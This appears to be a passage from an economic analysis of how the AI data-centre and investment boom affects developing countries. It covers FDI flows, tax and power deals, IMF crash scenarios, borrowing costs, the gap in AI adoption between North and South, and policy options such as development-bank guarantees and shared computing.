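| Destination of announced data-centre FDI, 2016 to September 2025 | $bn | Share |
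|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 336 | 42% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 244 | 31% |
| North America | 98 | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 49 | 6% |
| Africa | 33 | 4% |
| Middle East | 29 | 4% |
| Emerging Europe | 10 | 1% |

North America's share looks small because the table leaves out what American companies spend at home. The Asian total includes rich countries such as Japan and Australia. ByteDance's $40.6 billion project in Brazil does not seem to be in these figures, and adding it would nearly double Latin America's total.

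A data centre needs reliable electricity, fast fibre connections, land, permits and finance, and investors want predictable rules about moving data across borders. Malaysia and Indonesia have attracted large projects partly by simplifying their permits. Long-running power cuts put investors off in South Africa, as did the 2023 power shortages and a weak transmission grid in Vietnam.

Companies can train an AI model almost anywhere with enough cheap power, so they concentrate this work in a few large sites, and most developing countries have little chance of hosting it. Location matters more for answering users' questions, because delays grow with distance. A payments company that needs an answer in a fraction of a second may want a data centre nearby. This kind of demand, along with laws that require companies to keep data within the country, drives most of the building in developing Asia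 and Latin America.

The projects may be bigger than electricity planners expect. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use 946 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with Africa, the Middle East, and Central and South America each using only about 3. But the developer CloudHQ plans a 900-megawatt campus in Mexico that would use about 6 terawatt-hours a year if it ran at 80% of capacity, and the United Arab Emirates is planning a larger project. Either the projections are out of date or companies won't finish many of the campuses they have announced.

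In countries with weak grids, competition for electricity may do more harm than competition for capital. Data centres run day and night, and if the utility has no spare capacity, households and small firms may face more power cuts or higher bills. Aykut and colleagues warn that countries may burn more coal and gas to meet the demand. Some American states make large users pay for the grid connections they need, and Oregon created a separate tariff to protect households from the cost.

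### How much stays in the country

CloudHQ's Mexican campus would cost $4.8 billion and employ 7,200 people during construction, but only 900 permanently. That is more than $5 million for each permanent job. Google's promised $15 billion site in India is supposed to create 188,000 jobs, or one for every $80,000. The Indian figure comes from company announcements and presumably includes jobs at suppliers and customers, so the Mexican figure is a better guide to how many people a data centre itself employs.

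Aykut and colleagues do not estimate how much of the money stays in the host country, but a hypothetical example shows how imports reduce it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, 65% of which goes on imported servers and networking equipment, and half of the remaining $3.5 billion also goes on imports. Local builders and manufacturers would receive $1.75 billion. The country's statistics may show $10 billion of foreign investment, but $8.25 billion of it would leave to pay for imports.

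Once the data centre is running, its yearly effect depends heavily on the deal that the government made:

| Yearly effect on the host country ($m) | Full tax, power at cost | Tax holiday, cheap power |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of 700 permanent staff at $30,000 | 21 | 21 |
| Tax at 25% on $600m of profit | 150 | 0 |
| Loss from selling power 2 cents per kWh below cost | 0 | −100 |
| Total | 171 | −79 |

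The data centre benefits the country under the first deal and costs it money under the second, though the statistics would record the same amount of FDI for both. The example leaves out gains such as faster services for local companies. A data centre that signs a long contract for electricity can also help a solar or wind farm get a loan, which some developers have struggled to do.

Governments with enough bargaining power can raise a lot of tax from data centres. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has a dense cluster of them, expected nearly $900 million in tax from them in the 2025 financial year. A government competing with its neighbours for its first data centre is less likely to get such terms.

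### Africa's small share

The African Development Bank warned in November 2026 that Africa was gaining only limited benefits from the AI investment boom (Whitehead 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*). The bank says this is because African economies take part mainly as suppliers of raw materials with little value added (quoted in Camara 2026, *Intelligence artificielle*). The bank expects them to gain little in the short or medium term.

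The bank also estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035 if people across the continent get to use it. That would be about a third of present GDP, which is roughly $3 trillion. The estimate is little guide to how much African countries will earn from the construction boom.

African economies are growing despite missing out on hardware orders. In October the World Bank raised its 2026 forecast for the region from 4.1% to 4.3%, according to Polity's *World Bank raises Africa's 2026 growth forecast, urges AI investments* (2026). That is faster than the 3.7% the IMF expects for developing countries as a group. The region might have grown faster still if investors had put more money into its power stations and factories.

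### The IMF's scenarios

The IMF's October outlook considers three ways the AI boom could develop. 凤凰网 describes them as follows:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI raises productivity | Strong growth with inflation under control |
| AI delivers, but suppliers can't keep up | Higher inflation and interest rates and slower growth at first, with the productivity gains arriving later |
| AI or its profits disappoint | American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens |

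In the third scenario, world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, and both rich and poor countries would suffer. The IMF stresses that this is not a forecast and does not say which scenario is most likely.

A loss of 1.3% of world GDP is about $1.6 trillion at today's prices. The four largest American spenders plan about $730 billion of capex for 2026, so even if they stopped building altogether, the direct loss of demand would be less than half of the $1.6 trillion. Some of the rest would come from households. McKay estimates that gains on shares raise American consumption by as much as 1% of US GDP, about $320 billion a year, and much of that could disappear in a crash. The IMF's worst case therefore seems to include considerable further damage, such as banks lending less and companies outside the industry cancelling projects.

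Georgieva (2026) says in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth each year over the next decade. At that pace, it would take two to three years to make up for the worst-case loss in 2028.

The IMF warned in April that stronger competition could cut AI companies' profits even if AI made the economy more productive, and that investment and share prices could then fall abruptly. In that case poor countries might get cheaper AI services while lenders and shareholders took the losses. Georgieva adds that many foreigners own American AI assets, so the losses could spread around the world.

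Investors were already nervous during the October meetings. Chip makers' shares fell, as did the bonds of companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed selling shares to the public. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure over the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year.

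### Lower interest rates and a flight from risk

A crash would push developing countries' borrowing costs in two directions. The Treasury yield would fall because companies would borrow less, the Federal Reserve would probably cut its rate, and frightened investors would buy Treasuries. But those investors would also demand a wider spread from risky borrowers or stop lending to them.

After the dot-com crash, Mexico's dollar yield fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2002, while Brazil's rose by nearly six. The difference could look like this in a future crash, with made-up numbers:

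| Borrower | Treasury yield (points) | Spread (points) | Total borrowing cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade government, such as Indonesia | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Frontier market, such as Kenya | −1.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

The extra two points would cost Kenya $30 million a year on a new $1.5 billion bond. That is about ten times what the AI boom costs it on the same bond, if the boom has raised Treasury yields by 0.2 points. Kenya might also be unable to sell a bond for some months. If it had no debt falling due in that time, it could wait for spreads to narrow and then borrow more cheaply than now.

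In a slump, hardware exporters would lose orders well before lower interest rates helped them much. Suppose a country's AI hardware exports equal 10% of its GDP, the country adds 30% of their value itself, and orders fall by 30%. Exports would fall by 3% of GDP, and GDP would fall by 0.9%, before counting the effect of laid-off workers spending less. If the country has external debt of 60% of GDP and refinances a tenth of it each year, a one-percentage-point fall in its borrowing cost would save only 0.06% of GDP in the first year.

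The dollar weakens in the IMF's slump scenario, which could make dollar debts cheaper for some countries to repay. In most market scares, though, developing countries' currencies fall. Kenya's dollar debts would not become cheaper to repay if the dollar fell against the euro and the yen but not against the Kenyan shilling.

### Who would lose most

| Countries | Main danger in a slump | What would help |
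|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam | Fewer hardware orders | Export earnings saved during the boom |
| Mexico | Fewer hardware orders and weaker American demand for everything else it sells | Lower dollar yields |
| India, Brazil | Companies cancel data centres, and foreigners sell shares | Large domestic economies |
| Indonesia | Foreigners sell bonds | Lower dollar yields once the panic passes |
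| Kenya and other frontier markets | Wide spreads or no access to the bond market | Little debt falling due |
| Zambia, Chile | Lower copper prices | A weaker currency, which softens the blow to miners' local income |
| Poorest countries | Less aid and less money sent home by migrants | Cheaper fuel |

South Korea and Taiwan would probably suffer the largest falls in exports, but they can borrow far more easily than most of the countries in the table. Among developing countries, those that supply hardware look most exposed because they depend on the boom for income. Mexico has the added problem of selling so much else to the United States.

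The energy importers now doing worst might even gain from a mild slump, because a weaker world economy would use less oil, and a lower oil price would cut their import bills. The IMF assumes the price will average about $96 a barrel in 2026. But whether the Strait of Hormuz reopens would probably affect the price more than a fall in data-centre construction.

For countries that sell nothing to the AI industry, the IMF's second scenario, in which chip makers cannot keep up with demand, could be worse than a mild slump. Prices and interest rates would rise, and the Federal Reserve might have to tighten. Higher American rates have hurt developing countries more when Fed tightening caused them than when they had other causes. Taiwanese and Korean chip makers could charge more, and Malaysian factories might get extra orders, but Kenya would pay more to borrow and wait years for any gain in productivity.

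## What do these capital flows mean for who benefits from AI?

Kenya sells the AI industry little and hosts few data centres, yet an accountant in Nairobi can use the same AI model as an accountant in Ohio. A developing country can benefit from AI in four ways, which need very different amounts of local capital:

- People and companies can use AI services.
- Residents, pension funds or the government can own shares in AI companies.
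- The country can host the computers.
- It can have the electricity, internet connections and skills that make AI useful.

### Using AI services

A company in Senegal that uses a foreign AI model needs a phone or computer and an internet connection, but investors elsewhere have paid for the servers. More expensive capital affects the company mainly through the price of the service, and this effect is very small. If the AI boom raises the interest rate from 8% to 8.2%, the yearly cost of a server that lasts six years rises by about 0.6%.

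Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. It divides the world into a richer "Global North" and a poorer "Global South", roughly the IMF's advanced and developing economies. The second-quarter figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Microsoft's next report.

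| People using AI (%) | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Gap (points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap Microsoft describes has widened in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South hardly changed, because the share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the period. Gaps in percentage points usually widen while a new technology is spreading quickly from a low level, even if poorer countries are only a few years behind.

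AI use differs a lot among countries at similar income levels. RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), a Thai news report, puts the share of people using generative AI in the second quarter at 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% in Thailand. IT-Online puts South Africa's share in the first quarter at 23.1%, slightly ahead of Japan's. Thailand earns money from AI hardware, but the share of its people who use AI is little more than half South Africa's.

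AI use has been growing fastest in Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, it rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and about 25% in Vietnam and Cambodia. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to models that work better in local languages. On Japanese professional exams, accuracy rose from about 51% in earlier models to more than 90% in recent ones. If Microsoft is right, foreign developers made AI more useful to Thais without Thailand investing anything. But the evidence is mostly that use grew as the models improved, and Microsoft sells AI services.

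These figures probably understate the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries, because someone who asks one question in three months counts as much as someone who works with AI all day. The World Bank finds that people in developing countries use AI less often and for simpler purposes, partly because they lack digital skills and tools adapted to local needs. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products and then adjusts them for the devices people use. This adjustment is harder in countries where most people go online by phone.

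### Owning the companies

To own shares in AI companies, a country needs savings that it can invest abroad. Suppose its pension funds hold American shares worth 5% of GDP, with 40% of that in AI companies, which is about those companies' share of the US market. The funds would gain 0.5% of GDP if AI shares rose by a quarter and lose 1% if they halved. Malaysia or South Africa might have holdings on this scale, but the poorest countries have very little.

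More expensive capital helps countries that lend, like the poor region in the model by Alonso and colleagues, and hurts those that borrow, as most poor countries do. Some of the capital that developing countries lose to the AI boom leaves because their own savers want to invest in it. For example, a Malaysian pension fund that buys Nvidia shares has less money for Malaysian bonds.

The countries that host the companies and their computers also collect most of the tax. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxes on AI use, points out that a few rich countries have jurisdiction over the advanced chips and can decide how to tax them, while other countries have to rent computing from those countries. A tax on use would let Kenya raise revenue from AI services that Kenyans buy from abroad, but it would also make those services more expensive in a country where few people use them.

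### Hosting the computers

Very few countries host much AI computing. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. If companies build everything they have announced, the total would reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 81% in three countries and 93% in ten. Texas would have 12.1 gigawatts, more than all the countries outside the top three combined.

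Other measures show a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures shares by who owns the chips, projects that in 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5%, and all other countries except the United States 11% combined.

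The United States hosts more AI computing power than other rich countries, as well as poor ones. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that all of Europe's major AI data centres together have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Yet close to half of working-age people in Norway, Ireland and France use AI, compared with a third in the United States, which ranks 21st by this measure. A country therefore doesn't need to host the computers for its people to use AI.

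Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The paper counts about 256 data centres on the continent, compared with 540 in Britain, though these counts don't account for the size of each site. It argues that reliable electricity often decides where technology companies build. Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, while Kenya and North Africa have fairly stable grids.

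The cost of capital matters here mostly for local developers. Alphabet borrows at about the same rate whether it builds in India or Ohio, but a Nigerian company has to pay Nigerian rates. If Alphabet pays 6%, a $100 server that lasts six years costs it $20.34 a year. A company that borrows at 15% pays $26.42, or 30% more. Country risk accounts for almost all of that difference, so the local company would still pay far more than Alphabet without the AI boom's 0.2 percentage points.

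Hosting data centres also uses resources that people need for other things. Brookings notes that they compete with farms for water in Brazil and use about 20% of Ireland's electricity.

### Electricity, connections and skills

Most people who don't use AI lack something more basic than an AI subscription. Microsoft gives these shares of the population:

| Share of people (%) | Global North | Global South |
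|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| Use the internet | 90.1 | 65.7 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 |
| Use AI | 27.5 | 15.4 |

About 31% of internet users in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its new internet users took up AI at that 23% rate, AI use there would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half of the gap with the North. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people still offline tend to be poorer and less likely to do office work. Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates of AI use, so part of the relationship between the two comes from the method.

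Some parts of the South fare much worse than its average. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites 2024 figures showing that 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa were online, compared with 67% worldwide. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to take part in the AI economy.

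Interest rates matter more for this kind of investment because power lines last much longer than servers. The table shows the yearly payment on $100 of equipment when the owner borrows the full price and repays it in equal instalments over the equipment's life.

| Equipment | Life (years) | Payment at 8% ($) | Payment at 8.2% ($) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 6 | 21.63 | 21.76 | 0.6% |
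| Solar plant | 25 | 9.37 | 9.53 | 1.7% |
| Power line | 40 | 8.39 | 8.57 | 2.1% |

A rise in interest rates therefore adds more than three times as much to the cost of a power line as to the cost of a server, though the line's 2.1% increase is still small. The bigger difference is that American investors finance the server, while a Kenyan utility or the Kenyan government has to finance the line at Kenyan rates.

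Governments pay teachers mainly out of taxes, so higher borrowing costs affect schools through the budget. The boom might cost Kenya an extra $3 million to $5 million a year on a new $1.5 billion bond, enough to pay about a thousand teachers if each earned $4,000 a year. That loss is real but small for a country of more than 50 million people.

### The IMF's estimate of the gap

The most detailed estimate of how AI's gains will divide between countries is by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*. They estimate how much AI raises each region's productivity and put the results into the IMF's model of the world economy, which tracks trade, saving, investment and exchange rates. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from the same workers and equipment. The formula for a region's gain is roughly:

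gain = American gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (American preparedness × American exposure) × access

- **Exposure** is the share of workers in occupations whose tasks overlap a lot with what AI can do. It is up to 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, where many people farm or do manual work.
- **Preparedness** is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
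- **Access** is 1 if a region can get the chips and software it needs, and less if it can't.

Low-income countries score about 0.35 on AI preparedness, against 0.77 for the United States. Their exposure to AI, with each sector weighted by its share of GDP, is about 0.39, against 0.66 for the United States. If productivity gains are proportional to preparedness times exposure, the gain in low-income countries is (0.35 × 0.39) / (0.77 × 0.66), or about 27% of the American one.

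The size of the American gain is an assumption. Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity over ten years run from 0.7% to more than 12%, and Cerutti and colleagues use 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high case. The model then gives these increases in GDP after ten years:

| Region | High case (%) | Low case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
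| EU and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Other emerging markets, mostly in Asia | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Rest of the world | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline claim is that growth gains in advanced economies could be more than double those in low-income countries. In its table, the American gain is exactly double the gain in low-income countries, and the European gain is about 1.6 times the low-income gain. The claim does hold for the rest of the world, which is mainly other low-income countries. The GDP gap is smaller than the productivity gap, presumably because growth in rich countries also raises demand for what poor countries sell.

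The study only weakly supports the idea that capital flows cause the gap, because rich countries do not draw in capital in its model. AI makes American services such as health care and education cheaper, the dollar weakens, and exports rise. Higher investment partly offsets this, but the current accounts of the United States and other advanced economies still improve. Poorer countries fall behind anyway, because they start with fewer jobs exposed to AI and are less prepared for it.

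The model leaves out much of the present boom, including the rush to build data centres before productivity rises and the ownership of foreign companies. In reality, the United States was importing capital throughout the boom. The measure of exposure may also miss some of the gains in poor countries. A village without a doctor has no medical job for AI to affect, so the formula counts no benefit if people there start getting medical advice from a phone.

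Cerutti and colleagues also try two variations on the high case:

- In the first, developing countries other than China get only half the normal access to AI technology, for instance because of export controls. Their GDP gain shrinks by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries.
- In the second, developing countries become as well prepared as the best of their peers, which for low-income countries means a score of 0.48 instead of 0.38. The gap narrows but does not close.

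### Does the boom hold back the spread of AI?

One view is that the boom widens the gap between rich and poor countries by making capital scarcer or more expensive for the grids, internet connections and schools that poor countries need to use AI well. According to an article from United Nations University, AI is moving the advantage in trade from cheap labour and natural resources to data and digital infrastructure, so countries that can't pay for that infrastructure may also lose their old route to growth.

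The AI boom appears to draw too little capital from developing countries to widen the gap in AI use much. By the two-region model's estimate, this year's extra spending by the nine largest companies reduces investment in developing countries by about 1%. If internet access in the Global South would otherwise grow by two percentage points a year, and investment in networks also falls by 1%, access would grow by about 1.98 points instead. About a quarter of internet users there use AI, so the share of people using AI would grow by about 0.005 points less a year. The gap in AI use between the Global North and South is 12.6 points.

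The data on use support the same conclusion, but only weakly. The ratio between North and South stayed nearly constant while technology companies' spending about doubled. However, a power station that fails to get a loan in 2026 might have opened in 2030, so the damage would not show in today's figures. The average also doesn't show which countries would suffer most. If lenders drop a small solar project in Malawi to finance a large data centre in Brazil, people in the villages the solar project would have supplied still have no electricity.

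### Do rich countries pay for cheap AI?

The opposite view is that rich countries bear the cost and risk of the boom while everyone gets cheaper services. Something similar happened after the dot-com crash, when Indian companies bought undersea cables cheaply. Servers wear out much faster than cables, so the equivalent benefit today would be low prices for AI services while investors are still losing money, or models that anyone can download.

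Prices do look low. The newsletter writer scenarica reported in *The 12-Point Gap* (May 2026) that the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, about a tenth of what proprietary models cost. At that price, a clinic that sent 100 questions of 1,000 tokens each day would pay about 17 cents a day, plus a charge for the answers. A single price can't show a trend, and American data centres may have had little to do with DeepSeek's. Cerutti and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly needed less computing and fewer powerful chips than its competitors.

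A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 12% of a $2,000 income but about 0.3% of a $90,000 income. Free versions and cheap models therefore matter much more in Kenya than in Ohio.

AI use rose in almost every economy in the second quarter of 2026, which fits the idea that the benefits spread. It grew nearly as fast in the Global South as in the Global North. But people without an internet connection gain little from cheaper tokens.

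Developing countries also bear some of the cost through higher interest, and some of the risk if there is a crash. A country that relies on foreign services can lose access to them, and the IMF's case of restricted access shows how harmful that might be. Models with downloadable weights reduce this danger, because a local company can run them on rented or second-hand computers.

The second view fits the evidence on AI services better. The first is right about what poor countries lack, but most of them lacked it long before the boom. Cerutti and colleagues point out that M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile payment system, spread widely without Kenyans first getting bank branches. It still needed a phone network, which somebody had to pay for.

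### Adopting AI or building it

Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* advises governments to focus on adopting AI. Many have high debts and little room in their budgets for expensive AI industrial policies, whose full cost is often poorly measured. They can instead improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argued, as reported in Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*, that the gains come from the unglamorous work of adoption and that poorer countries shouldn't join the race to build the largest model.

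Adopting AI is the cheapest remedy, and the data on use support it. South Africans use AI about as much as the Japanese do without having built a leading model. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. But adoption costs money, because much of the advice amounts to providing electricity, internet connections and skills.

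Some researchers think larger countries could train a national model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) finds that Brazil and Mexico could each train a usable model about the size of one of DeepSeek's. It compares newer and older chips over training runs of 90 and 150 days. For the same total amount of computing, the longer run needs 40% fewer chips, which also reduces the load on the grid.

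Brazil could afford to build such a model, but that doesn't mean it should. Anyone can already download DeepSeek's weights, so Brazil would be paying mainly for better Portuguese, control over the data, and people who know how to train models. Adapting an existing model could provide much of this for less money.

A column in The National (2026) argues that countries can't leap to AI capacity the way many went straight to mobile phones without building landlines, because it takes data centres, land and gigawatts of steady power. This is true of running AI on a large scale at home, but a ministry using a foreign model to answer letters needs much less.

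### Cheaper loans and guarantees

Development banks can reduce the cost of capital directly. On a $100 million solar plant financed over 25 years, a development-bank loan at 3% instead of 8% would cut the yearly payment by 39%, from $9.37 million to $5.74 million. That saving is more than 20 times the extra payment caused by the 0.2 percentage points that the AI boom may have added to interest rates, so a fairly small number of low-interest loans could offset the higher financing costs of many other projects.

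If the development bank borrows at 5%, the loan's repayments are worth about $81 million to it today, so it gives up $19 million before any losses from default. Development banks raise much of their money by selling bonds, and their borrowing costs rise with Treasury yields. If they have a fixed subsidy budget, the AI boom slightly reduces the number of plants they can support by raising yields.

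A guarantee uses less cash. Suppose lenders think a solar developer has a 5% chance of defaulting each year and that they would lose 60% of their money if it did. They need about 3 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If a development bank guarantees half of the loan, they need only 1.5 points. The other 1.5 points of expected loss move to the development bank, and public money has to cover them.

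Guarantees are therefore most useful when private lenders overestimate the risk, or when the development bank makes default less likely. A government that needs the World Bank's next loan may be more careful to pay a power company that the bank has backed. Guarantees do less good when they go to projects that would have found lenders anyway, and the large projects bankers prefer are the most likely to find lenders without a guarantee.

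### Local bond markets and reserves

A government that borrows in its own currency from local savers depends less on foreign investors. The IMF's study of market scares and the low or falling local yields in several African countries in September 2026 are decent evidence that this helps.

Borrowing in local currency can be cheaper than borrowing in dollars, even at a higher interest rate, if the currency loses enough value. Kenya's ten-year yield in shillings was 12.5%, while the typical dollar yield for countries with weak credit was about 9%. At those rates, borrowing in shillings would be cheaper for Kenya if the shilling lost more than about 3% a year against the dollar.

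The main drawback is that a government can crowd out domestic companies. A Kenyan bank that earns 12.5% from government bonds has little reason to lend to a small internet provider. Attracting new long-term savers, such as pension funds and insurers, deepens the market at little cost to the budget, but it can take decades.

There is also good evidence that large foreign currency reserves protect countries in market scares, but they are expensive. If a government borrows at 9% and keeps the money in Treasury bonds that pay 5%, each $1 billion of reserves costs $40 million a year, about ten times what the AI boom might add to the yearly cost of Kenya's new bond. Reserves make sense as insurance against a sudden loss of lenders.

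If many countries build reserves at once, as they did after the crises of the late 1990s, they send more capital to the United States. That would lower Treasury yields a little and make it cheaper for technology companies to borrow.

### Shared computers

*How developing countries can make the most of AI*, an opinion article in Arab News, suggests that developing countries pool their resources, as European countries did at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because none of them can afford the necessary investment alone. Pooling would lower the cost to each country, but they would have to keep paying to replace equipment. If ten countries split the cost of a $1 billion data centre equally, and 65% of that went on equipment that lasts six years, each would pay about $11 million a year for replacements, plus its share of electricity and staff.

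The countries would also have to agree on where to put a shared data centre. In Africa, the places with reliable power are mostly those that already have data centres, so the jobs and tax revenue would go to South Africa, Kenya or North Africa, while countries such as Malawi helped pay for it. For ordinary use, renting foreign computing is probably cheaper. A shared centre makes more sense for researchers working on African languages, who may find commercial services too expensive, or for health records that governments don't want to send abroad. A few hundred well-used chips might be enough for these purposes and would cost a small fraction of $1 billion.
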